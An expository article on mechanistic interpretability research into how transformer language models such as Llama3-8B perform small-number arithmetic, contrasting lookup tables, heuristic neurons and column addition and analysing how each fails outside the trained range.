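# Lookup-table mechanisms in language models and how they fail outside the trained range

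## What would it mean for a language model to look an answer up instead of working it out?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, so nobody writes down the steps by which it gets from "36 + 59 =" to "95". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the network's internals. Researchers studying simple calculations have often found many narrow detectors, each covering one range or pattern of inputs, instead of the general procedure they might have expected.

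Whether a model looks an answer up or works it out affects how far anyone can trust it with unfamiliar inputs. A general procedure for addition works even on numbers that nobody has added before, while a table of stored sums is no help with a sum it lacks. The detectors fit neither description neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorized answers.

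### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, as are practically all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or numbers. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number of up to three digits, so it can give the answer to a small sum in one step, which makes it convenient for research.

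The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

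Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions. In "36 + 59 =", the answer has to appear after the equals sign, so attention must bring 36 and 59 there. An attention head gives each token up to that point a weight, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each position separately.

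After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that because the final vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the score of "95" is also a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with a separate term for each attention head and each feed-forward layer. We can therefore ask how much any single component contributed to the answer.

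The feed-forward layer splits further, into neurons. If *x* is the stream vector at one position, the layer computes

output(*x*) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(*x* · kᵢ).

Here kᵢ is the list of input weights of neuron *i* and vᵢ is its list of output weights. Training fixes both. The dot product *x* · kᵢ measures how well the stream matches the input weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU in older models, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation. The neuron always adds a multiple of vᵢ to the stream, and the input changes only aᵢ, so the model can give a new answer to a new input only by combining the same vectors in different amounts.

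Most recent models use a gated version of this layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, and the one that caught on, SwiGLU, gives each neuron two readings of the stream and multiplies them:

aᵢ = Swish(*x* · gᵢ) × (*x* · uᵢ).

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. With model size and amount of computation held equal, the log-perplexity (prediction error) of Shazeer's test model fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

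Because the two readings are multiplied and the second can be negative, the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also found that many neurons "double check", meaning that the two readings use nearly unrelated directions that still seem to stand for the same concept.

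A simplified, hypothetical example shows how a gated neuron can detect a range. If one direction in the stream carried the size *s* of a result, a plain ReLU neuron reading that direction could fire for everything above or below a threshold, but not only for values between two thresholds. A gated neuron could do this if its gate read *s* − 150 and its other reading were 180 − *s*. Below 150, the gate would be nearly closed. Between 150 and 180, the activation would be positive, reaching 15 × 15 = 225 at 165. At 200, however, it would be 50 × (−20) = −1,000, a strong effect in the opposite direction. Real models encode numbers in more complicated ways, but the example shows that a neuron that acts like a lookup-table entry within one range can still affect the output outside it.

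### Neurons as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the formula for the plain layer as a memory, where kᵢ is a key that matches a pattern in the input and vᵢ is the value stored under it. (Attention also has keys and values, but those are different quantities.) To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for recurring patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another in layer 13 responded to text that broke off partway through a time range. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface wording, while those in upper layers mostly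 matched topics.

The evidence on the value side is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to see which token it promoted most, then checked whether that token came next in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to about 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. Even so, very few neurons amount to a plain entry of the form "after this pattern, predict this word". The passages with the highest activations also reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly, which is most of the time.

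The layer's overall behaviour looks even less like retrieval of a single entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the layer adds their entries together. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. The exceptions were often common words like "the" or very short inputs, and Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may cache very frequent patterns.

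### From stored answers to a general algorithm

A lookup table, in the strict sense, stores answers for particular inputs, or for cells of neighbouring inputs, and retrieves them. It has no rule for inputs outside what it has stored. A general algorithm gives the right answer for every valid input, including inputs of sizes never seen in training. Many mechanisms could fall between the two, and two-digit addition is a convenient example.

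A complete lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. Each entry gives only its own sum, so a table that lacks 36 + 59 can't supply it from the entry for 36 + 58. Extending the table to three-digit numbers takes a million entries.

A more compact scheme, called tiling, covers the possible sums, 0 to 198, with overlapping detectors. Each detector is active on a stretch of twenty values, and a new stretch begins every ten. The sum 95 falls in the stretches from 80 to 99 and from 90 to 109, and since both detectors are active, the answer must lie between 90 and 99. About twenty detectors are enough to narrow any sum to a range of ten values.

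A second set of detectors can handle the last digit, using a small table of the 100 pairs of final digits to record, for example, that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Each detector is a heuristic, a simple pattern that raises the scores of all the answers consistent with it. For 36 + 59, two range detectors raise the score of every number from 90 to 99, and one last-digit detector raises the score of every number ending in 5. Only 95 gets a boost from all three, while its nearest rivals, such as 85 and 94, get two. A sum over neurons can therefore produce an answer that no neuron stores, which is how a bag of heuristics differs from a list of memorised sums. Roughly 120 detectors can replace 10,000 entries, and they can get a particular pair right even if training never included it, as long as training covered the ranges and final digits involved.

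This scheme has no separate step for carrying a one, so the range detectors have to account for the carry, which requires a good enough estimate of the total. If earlier layers read each number to within 2, the estimate of the sum is off by at most 4, which leaves nine candidates, all with different last digits. If they only round each number to the nearest ten, 36 + 59 becomes "about 100, give or take 10". Both 95 and 105 fall in that range and end in 5, so a scheme of this kind can give answers that are wrong by exactly ten.

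Column addition, the method taught in schools, works out a sum one column at a time instead of looking up the whole answer. To add 36 and 59, you first add six and nine to get fifteen, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then you add three, five and the carried one to get nine, which makes 95. The method uses a table of single-digit sums, a rule for carrying, and an instruction to move one column left and repeat until no digits remain. The same steps also work for forty-digit numbers.

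Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the same alternatives, memorised tables or the longhand method, for how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku might add numbers. The researchers found that the model uses parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. This is much closer to the scheme between those two alternatives.

### Two meanings of "lookup table"

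People use "lookup table" for two separate claims. One is that the model has internal units that store responses to particular cells of input. The other is about how the model generalises: it gives right answers on the cells that training covered and has no basis for an answer elsewhere. The second claim does not necessarily follow from the first.

A method that uses a lookup table can still work for numbers of any length. Column addition does, because it applies the same table of one hundred single-digit sums to each column and carries when needed. Failure outside a limited range doesn't require a table either. A mechanism could represent numbers as positions on a dial with 100 marks and add them by turning the dial. It would follow an arithmetical rule and store no sums. It would correctly answer 95 for 36 + 59, but for 46 + 59 it would answer 5 instead of 105.

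So a researcher who finds narrow detectors still has to find out what combines them. Good scores on familiar problems don't help much in identifying the mechanism, since the full table, the bag of heuristics and column addition can all score 100% on sums of two-digit numbers.

### How researchers look inside

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position of Llama3-8B, with 1,000 possible answers to choose from. They could read off the correct answer reliably only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on. A result like this shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it, since a probe may pick up something that no later layer reads. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes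 many such findings from 2016 to 2019 and urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. These probes also can't output 1,200, whatever the model has computed, because it isn't one of their 1,000 possible answers.

**Learned features** address the problem that one concept may spread over many neurons. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions are easy to label. But the rebuilding is imperfect, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe error terms that nobody can interpret, concepts that split across several features, and features that absorb parts of others. Anthropic acknowledges that its feature-based method captures only a fraction of the computation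 even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tool rather than the model. Researchers disagree about whether features are a better unit than neurons. Arora and colleagues found that descriptions in terms of neurons can be just as compact, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title.

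**Ablation** tests dependence. The researcher switches a component off, or more often sets it to its average over many prompts, because a value of zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The same operation tests a circuit, the small set of components that supposedly carries out a task. The researcher ablates everything else and computes

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated),

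where each term is a measure of performance on the task. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. They measured this on problems that the model already got right, with operands and results no larger than 1,000, so the score says nothing about larger numbers. Nor does ablation reveal what a component computes. Removing a part that merely delivers the number 59 does as much damage as removing the part that adds it.

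**Activation patching** is more informative on that point. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "226 − 68 =", and replaces one component's activity with the activity it had on another prompt, say "21 + 17 =". If the probability shifts from 158 towards 38, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. These prompts differ in both numbers and in the operation, so the shift could reflect any of those differences. Pairs that differ in a single digit show more precisely what the component carries.

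Patching can also repair errors. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and identified neurons that matter in all three formats. Where a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, they copied the activity of those neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most errors overall and more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share one circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. That seems right, but they patched the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer. The copied activity may have included the finished answer, in which case the repair shows where the answer is but not how the model got it.

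## How should each kind of mechanism behave outside the trained range?

A stored table, a bag of heuristics and column addition should produce different errors on unfamiliar sums, so most of the evidence about which one a model uses comes from its wrong answers. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data, and an arithmetic problem can be unlike it in three ways. For example, a model might have been trained only on sums of two numbers up to 99.

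Outside the trained range, a model may meet larger values, such as a total of 250 when the totals in training stopped at 198, or longer inputs, with more digits or more terms. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) defines the case of longer inputs as learning from problems with at most *n* items and then facing problems with more. Solving those longer problems is called length generalisation. The model may also meet an unseen combination, such as 36 + 59 when both numbers are familiar but have never appeared together. A longer input doesn't always have a larger total. For example, adding up six ones takes a longer input than 36 + 59 but gives a much smaller total.

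Unseen combinations of small numbers are enough to distinguish some mechanisms. If training leaves out a few hundred random pairs, a full table should fail on exactly those pairs, while a bag of heuristics should get nearly all of them right. A harder test leaves out every pair in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, which removes 100 of the 10,000 pairs. A bag of heuristics then has no last-digit detector for 36 + 59, so its answer should be in the nineties but have the wrong final digit. Column addition that uses one digit table for all columns could still succeed, because it could have learned 6 + 9 from the tens column of a sum like 62 + 91.

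### Why a longer number is not a bigger input

A language model uses each token to select one vector from a fixed list, so the input values don't grow with the size of the number. A long number such as 9,999,999 just takes more tokens than 9. As *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, nothing in that list guarantees that the vector for 10 lies near the vector for 11, or records that 10 is smaller.

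How many tokens a number takes depends on the model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while OpenAI's open models and Llama3-8B group up to three digits. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token "123" therefore stands for 1,230 in 1234 and for 123,000 in 123456. At that token's position, the model can't yet tell which, because it can't attend to later tokens. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas made the grouping start from the right, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

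A different design would make a number's size part of the input. *xVal* (2023) describes a model for scientific data that uses a single number token and places each value along one direction of the vector space, so that larger numbers lie further along it. Ordinary language models have to learn a similar representation during training, and to some extent they do. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used linear probes to read the values of numbers from hidden states, and could change a model's answers by adding vectors to those states.

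So "larger values" has to refer to quantities that the model constructs internally, which can leave the trained range even when the tokens don't. In Llama3-8B, 700 and 800 are single tokens, but their sum needs two. Tests on long numbers usually change value and length together, so it's hard to tell whether value or length caused a drop such as GPT-5.4's, from 76.6% exact answers in the tested domain to 40.2% outside it.

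### One quantity, several mechanisms

Suppose a model has computed an internal quantity *x*, such as a sum, and one mechanism has to output its value. Training covered values from 5 to 95, and the test value is 130.

Start with tiling. Ten detectors have their peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and each reaches 10 to either side. The detector with its peak at *c* has the activation

d(*x*) = max(0, 1 − |*x* − *c*| / 10),

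and the output is the sum of every *c* multiplied by its detector's activation. At 37, the detector at 35 has activation 0.8 and the one at 45 has 0.2, and the others are silent. The output is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 45 = 28 + 9 = 37. The scheme is exact for every value between 5 and 95, including fractions that never occurred in training, so within its range it does much better than a list of stored answers.

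The lookup table fails quickly just past 95. Only the last detector is active there, and its activation is falling, so the output is 47.5 at an input of 100 and zero from 105 onwards. At 130, all ten detectors are inactive, and a real network's output would then depend on its other components.

If the last detector instead stays fully on for every input above 95, the output is 95 for an input of 130 and still 95 for an input of a million. This is called **saturation**. The two versions agree everywhere in the trained range, so fitting the training data does not favor either one.

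A periodic code fails differently, by giving a number outside the trained range the same code as one inside it. A Fourier feature represents a number by its phase on a wave of fixed period, as a clock hand shows the hour by its position. With periods of 10 and 100, the number 37 is 7 tenths of the way round the short cycle and 37 hundredths of the way round the long one. The numbers 30 and 130 both have phases of 0 and 30 hundredths, so the mechanism reads 130 as 30. This confusion is called **aliasing**. The error is always a whole multiple of 100, and researchers have observed an echo at plus 100 in a language model. Adding a third wave with a period of 1,000 would only move the problem out to 1,000.

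Outside the trained range, a ReLU unit continues along its last slope. If that slope is exactly 1, an input of 130 correctly gives 130. If training left the slope at 0.98 above 95, an input of 130 gives 129.3, and an input of 1,000 gives about 982. Rounding to the nearest whole number corrects this error only for whole-number inputs up to 119.

Column addition works from the digits and doesn't need an estimate of *x*, so 95 + 35 still gives 130. However, each additional column is another chance for error. If a model got each column right 99% of the time, it would get a forty-digit sum right only about 67% of the time. Its accuracy could therefore decline gradually with length even if it was following the general procedure.

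A bag of heuristics can combine several of these failures. Suppose the correct answer ends in 0. If the range detectors saturate at the top, they favour 90 to 99, while the last-digit detectors still correctly favour numbers ending in 0, so the answer is 90. A test value of 195 can't distinguish a saturated mechanism from one that aliases, because both give 95.

### What a network can continue

Xu and colleagues (2021) proved the straight-line behaviour for one class of networks, showing that fully connected ReLU networks approach a linear function along any direction away from the origin. Intuitively, each ReLU unit adds one bend and a network has finitely many units, so the function has no more bends far enough out. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) spells out the conditions. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of what gradient descent converges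 to in very wide networks, and covers only ReLU. It also shows that these networks learn to extrapolate a linear target if the training data are diverse enough.

The theorem bears on tiling as well, because a triangular detector can be made from three ReLU units. For the detector at 95, the recipe is

d(*x*) = [ReLU(*x* − 85) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 95) + ReLU(*x* − 105)] / 10.

Beyond 105, the three slopes (1, −2 and 1) cancel. But if training never goes past 95, it never tests the third unit. If that unit's weight were 0.9 instead of 1, the detector's activation would be −0.25 at 130 and −8.95 at 1,000, and the output at 1,000 would fall to about −850.

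Rocha and colleagues generalise the point into a criterion they call exactness at inference. They hold that a model extrapolates only if its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data, so that the two agree on every valid input by construction. A close fit on the training region does not by itself meet this criterion, however small the error.

Their test case is *x*². They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on values from −3 to 3 and evaluated them from −6 to 6. All three types fitted the trained region almost perfectly, then parted company:

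- The ReLU network continued roughly along 6*x* − 9, the tangent at 3. At 6 that line gives 27, where the right answer is 36.
- The sigmoid network, whose units level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A saturated output therefore needn't sit at the last trained value, which here was 9.
- The network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, tracked the curve best inside the test window. Much further out it also became linear, with outputs of about 1,100 and 1,180 at 200 and −200, where the right answer is 40,000.

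The GELU result shows why a network's behaviour shouldn't be inferred from a single unit. One GELU unit is flat on one side, but the trained network had 34 units facing one way and 30 facing the other, so its output grew on both sides. Of 15 such networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides.

More data within the range doesn't fix the problem. In another run, Rocha and colleagues raised the number of training points from 5 to 150 for a network with twelve hidden units. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but mainly because the network, which was still joining straight lines, put the bends between them in better places.

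A ReLU network can extend some functions correctly to any distance. One is the absolute value |*x*|, which consists of two straight pieces, provided the training data include the corner. For this to work, Rocha and colleagues require that the network be able to represent the function exactly and that the data include every bend. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on only three, it would not produce the other forty-seven.

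This helps to explain why addition is awkward. The sum of two quantities is linear, so a ReLU network could in principle extend it indefinitely. But a language model has to write the sum in digits, and as the sum grows, its last digit repeatedly rises from 0 to 9 and drops back to 0, tracing a sawtooth. A network that learned each tooth separately can't be expected to produce the next one, while a periodic code or a digit-by-digit procedure repeats the pattern without learning each tooth.

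The criterion seems right about what can be guaranteed at any distance from the trained range. It is less useful for predicting how soon a model will fail, because a language model chooses among separate tokens and small errors don't change its choice, as with the slope of 0.98. Approximate mechanisms can therefore give perfect answers well past the trained range. Differentiable inductive logic programming, a method that Rocha and colleagues cite, is at the other extreme. It uses gradient descent to search for a logic program and then runs the program itself. From examples with the integers 0 to 6, it learned a program that works for integers of any size.

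In a sense, every trained network looks things up. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend a 2020 formula by Pedro Domingos that expresses a trained model's output as its initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. An example counts for more if adjusting the weights to fit it would also have changed the output on the new input. They find that extrapolation fails where new inputs align poorly with what training stored. But the formula would hold just as well for a network that had learned column addition by gradient descent, so it can't be used to determine whether a network has learned a lookup table or a general algorithm.

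### What changes in a transformer

The networks in these proofs and experiments are much simpler than a language model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) shows that transformers can approximate continuous piecewise linear functions, but only on a bounded domain. Outside that domain, three features of the transformer architecture change the predictions.

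**Normalisation** can make a mechanism saturate even when none of its units does. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, usually at the input to each layer. Suppose one direction of the stream carries *x* and the rest has a fixed length of 100. Dividing by the total length turns *x* into *x* / √(*x*² + 100²). A value of 95 becomes 0.69 and 130 becomes 0.79, but 1,000 and 2,000 become 0.995 and 0.999, which later layers can barely distinguish.

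Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single normalisation step bounds the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network, however far the input is from the training data. In their small experiments, the outputs of networks without the step continued the local trend, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off. On proteins larger than any in training, the normalised networks explained about 50% of the variance and the plain one 31%. A bounded output can still be wrong, and they note that continuing the trend would be a better guess for some data.

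Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the output on unfamiliar inputs is often close to the best constant guess, the one a model would make if it couldn't see the input. On these inputs, the signal lined up poorly with the weights and shrank from layer to layer, so the network's fixed bias terms mostly determined the output. The pattern held for image models and for a transformer that classified text, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs. In the ten-detector example with values spread evenly, the best constant under squared error is 50. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be a spread of probability over common answers.

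**Gated neurons** multiply two readings of the stream, so an active one contributes a curve with an *x*² term where a plain ReLU unit contributes a straight line, as Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, explains. This enlarges the set of functions that a network can represent exactly. Two SwiGLU neurons can compute *x*² for every *x*:

Swish(*x*) × *x* + Swish(−*x*) × (−*x*) = *x*².

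A very small gated network can therefore represent the function that all three of Rocha and colleagues' networks failed on. Training may not find that solution, though. Queiruga measured how well small gated models fit curves inside a range, and did not test extrapolation. Gated neurons can also make larger errors than ungated ones. The hypothetical gated detector for results between 150 and 180 would output −697,000 for a result of 1,000 unless normalisation restrained it. The gate would not limit the output, since *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that the gate stays roughly linear for large positive readings.

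**Attention** takes a weighted average, so it can't produce a value outside the range of those it averages, and its weights sum to 1 however many tokens there are. Veličković and colleagues prove that with a finite vocabulary, every weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows. They trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was concentrated on the right item at that size but became more spread out as they doubled the number of items.

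How quickly attention blurs as the input grows depends on the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that gap averaged 5.69 on a file of about 4,000 tokens. Even if one token had the top score and all the rest had the bottom one, that gap would give the top token only 95% of the weight among 16 tokens, 23% among 1,000 and 7% among 4,000. Blurring should therefore cause trouble on very long inputs, but it poorly explains why a model that can add four-digit numbers fails on six-digit ones, since the input is only a few tokens longer.

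### Telling the mechanisms apart

Measuring only accuracy would not distinguish most of these cases, because they would all count as failures. The table is based on the example above, with training on values from 5 to 95.

| Mechanism | Answer at 130 | Expected error outside the range | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of sums | A default guess | Any missing pair fails, even between familiar numbers | Random held-out pairs fail inside the range |
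| Tiling, detectors fall silent | 0, or a constant such as 50 | The same default for all large values | Detectors are inactive and the answer ignores the input |
| Tiling, last detector stays on | 95 | Answers stick near the top of the range | The last detector is active for every large value |
| Periodic code (10 and 100) | 30 | Off by exact multiples of 100 | The last two digits stay right |
| ReLU units | 130 if the slope is exactly 1 | Grows steadily for a wrong slope, faster for a curved target | Outputs lie on a straight line past the edge |
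| Gated neurons | Depends on the fitted curve | Can grow with the square of the distance until normalisation flattens it | Outputs curve past the edge, then level off |
| Bag of heuristics | 90, if range detectors saturate | Some properties of the answer right, others wrong | Removing range neurons changes the size but not the last digit |
| Column addition | 130 | None, or a gradual decline with length | Errors begin at a single column or carry |
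| Blurred attention | 130 in a short prompt | Grows with the number of tokens | The same sum fails when unrelated text surrounds it |

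## How do language models add and subtract small numbers?

Much of the research on how models handle small sums starts from a study by Nikankin and colleagues, which examined four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older models from the research group EleutherAI, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt contained only the problem to solve, such as "226 − 68 =".

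Both numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the answer had to fit in a single token. The limit for a single token is 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the older two, so the study left out negative answers and many large products. In division only the whole part counted, which makes 45 ÷ 4 equal to 11. Accuracy varied a lot:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
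| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The older models' division scores are inflated because half of the allowed division problems have the answer 0. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which usually, but not always, gets these problems right.

### How the numbers reach the answer

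To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers used activation patching with a second, randomly chosen problem, and scored each replacement with

effect = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

Here r is the correct answer, r′ is the answer to the other problem, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is large if the patch makes r′ more likely or r less likely. Both terms are ratios, so raising the probability of r′ from 0.1% to 1% produces a large effect even though the model would still not give that answer.

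Llama3-8B does the calculation in three stages. The first feed-forward layer works on each number separately and adds information about it. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy information to the last position. One head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all use these three heads. Multiplication needs seventeen more, while the other operations need three more each. From layer 16 on, the feed-forward layers at the last position produce the answer.

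This circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. The researchers then patched individual neurons in the later layers and ranked them by their effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high when every other neuron in those layers was held at its average. Over 16 layers, this is 3,200 neurons for each operation. The sets differ between operations, and the neurons that two operations share make up 54% of their combined set on average.

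### What the neurons respond to

For each of these neurons, the researchers drew a grid with the first number on one side and the second on the other, and coloured each cell by how strongly the neuron fired. A neuron that responds to a range of sums shows up as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a single number as a stripe. They sorted the patterns into five types:

- **Range.** The neuron fires when one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval. One addition neuron in layer 31 responds to results from 240 to 270, and its output most strongly promotes the tokens 254, 255, 253 and 256.
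- **Modulo.** The neuron fires when a value leaves a particular remainder. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13. Its favourite tokens include 585, 936, 546 and 637, which are all multiples of 13.
- **Digit pattern.** The neuron fires when certain digits appear in certain places. Another addition neuron in layer 31 responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place and promotes 164, 163, 464 and 363.
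- **Identical operands.** The neuron fires when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, one such neuron promotes 0.
- **Multiple results.** The neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The researchers used this type only for division.

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both numbers and promotes answers that fit. An indirect heuristic responds to only one number, which is too little to determine the answer, and its output often makes no sense as an answer. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 responds to numbers below 100, but the tokens it promotes most are 922, 169 and 322. Later neurons seem to use its output, so the "bag" of heuristics is at least partly ordered, with some feeding others.

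### Working through 226 − 68

The correct answer is 158. One neuron that fires on this problem, number 12439 in layer 24, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. It raises the score of 158 but also the scores of nearby numbers, so other neurons have to narrow the choice.

Suppose, to simplify, that three other direct heuristics fire: one for even results, one for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and one for results with a 5 in the tens place. If each of the four neurons adds one point to every number that fits its heuristic, 158 gets four points. Several other numbers get three, including 168 (wrong tens digit), 153 (odd) and 258 (outside the range). The model answers 158 because it leads by one point.

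If the range neuron did not fire, 58, 158 and 258 would tie on three points each, and small differences elsewhere would decide the hundreds digit. The real model has far more neurons, which fire with different strengths and sometimes fail to fire when they should. But the example shows why the strength of each push can matter as much as the number of neurons that apply.

### How the researchers assigned labels

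With 3,200 neurons for each operation, the researchers needed an automatic way to match neurons to heuristics. For a given neuron and heuristic, the procedure was:

1. Measure the neuron's activation on every pair of numbers. For a direct heuristic, multiply this by how strongly the neuron's output promotes the correct answer to that pair.
2. Count the pairs that fit the heuristic, and call this number *k*.
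3. Take the *k* pairs with the highest scores for the neuron.
4. If at least 60% of those pairs fit the heuristic, give the neuron that label.

In subtraction, 4,216 of the 45,451 pairs with a result of zero or more fit the heuristic "result between 150 and 180". A neuron gets this label if at least 2,530 of its own top 4,216 pairs, or 60%, fit the heuristic. For a neuron unrelated to the result, only about 9% would fit, so the threshold is strict here. It is much less strict for "the first number is even", because about half of all pairs fit that heuristic and an unrelated neuron would already reach about 50%.

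The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the top neurons, and many got several. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the rest. There were no known correct labels to check against, so they set the threshold by manually estimating how many false matches and misses it produced. They also chose the categories after looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human ideas on the model.

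Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for single neurons whose effect on the answer depends on a particular property of the sum. They found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit, but almost none for remainders other than the last digit (the remainder after dividing by 10). The exceptions were one neuron that separates odd from even sums and one that responds to sums that aren't multiples of 5. Both properties depend only on the last digit, so these results are what one would expect from a model that works in base ten.

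The tens-digit neurons were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may instead track the approximate size of the sum. Neurons in the arithmetic circuit can also respond to things other than arithmetic. One that fires for a 6 in the tens place had an automatically generated description about Lyndon B. Johnson, presumably because it also responds to text about the 1960s.

Estimates of how many neurons take part also depend on the method. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama3-8B. These groups included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average.

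### What happens when the neurons are removed

A label describes when a neuron fires, but the neuron might still have little effect on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect the answer in two ways, using only problems the model had solved correctly.

The first experiment set all neurons with a given label to zero and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic with accuracy on 100 that didn't. For example, switching off the neurons for an even first number should reduce accuracy more on 226 − 68 than on 227 − 68. For most heuristics, accuracy did fall more on the problems that fit. On those problems, it fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

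That leaves most of the answers correct. The researchers give two reasons: some neurons don't fire on all the problems that fit their label, and several kinds of heuristic contribute to each answer, so the others can make up for the loss. In the four-neuron example, 158 would lose a point but might still have the highest score.

The second experiment removed several kinds of heuristic at once. For each problem, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply, given the two numbers and the correct answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons matched to heuristics that didn't apply. This happened in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

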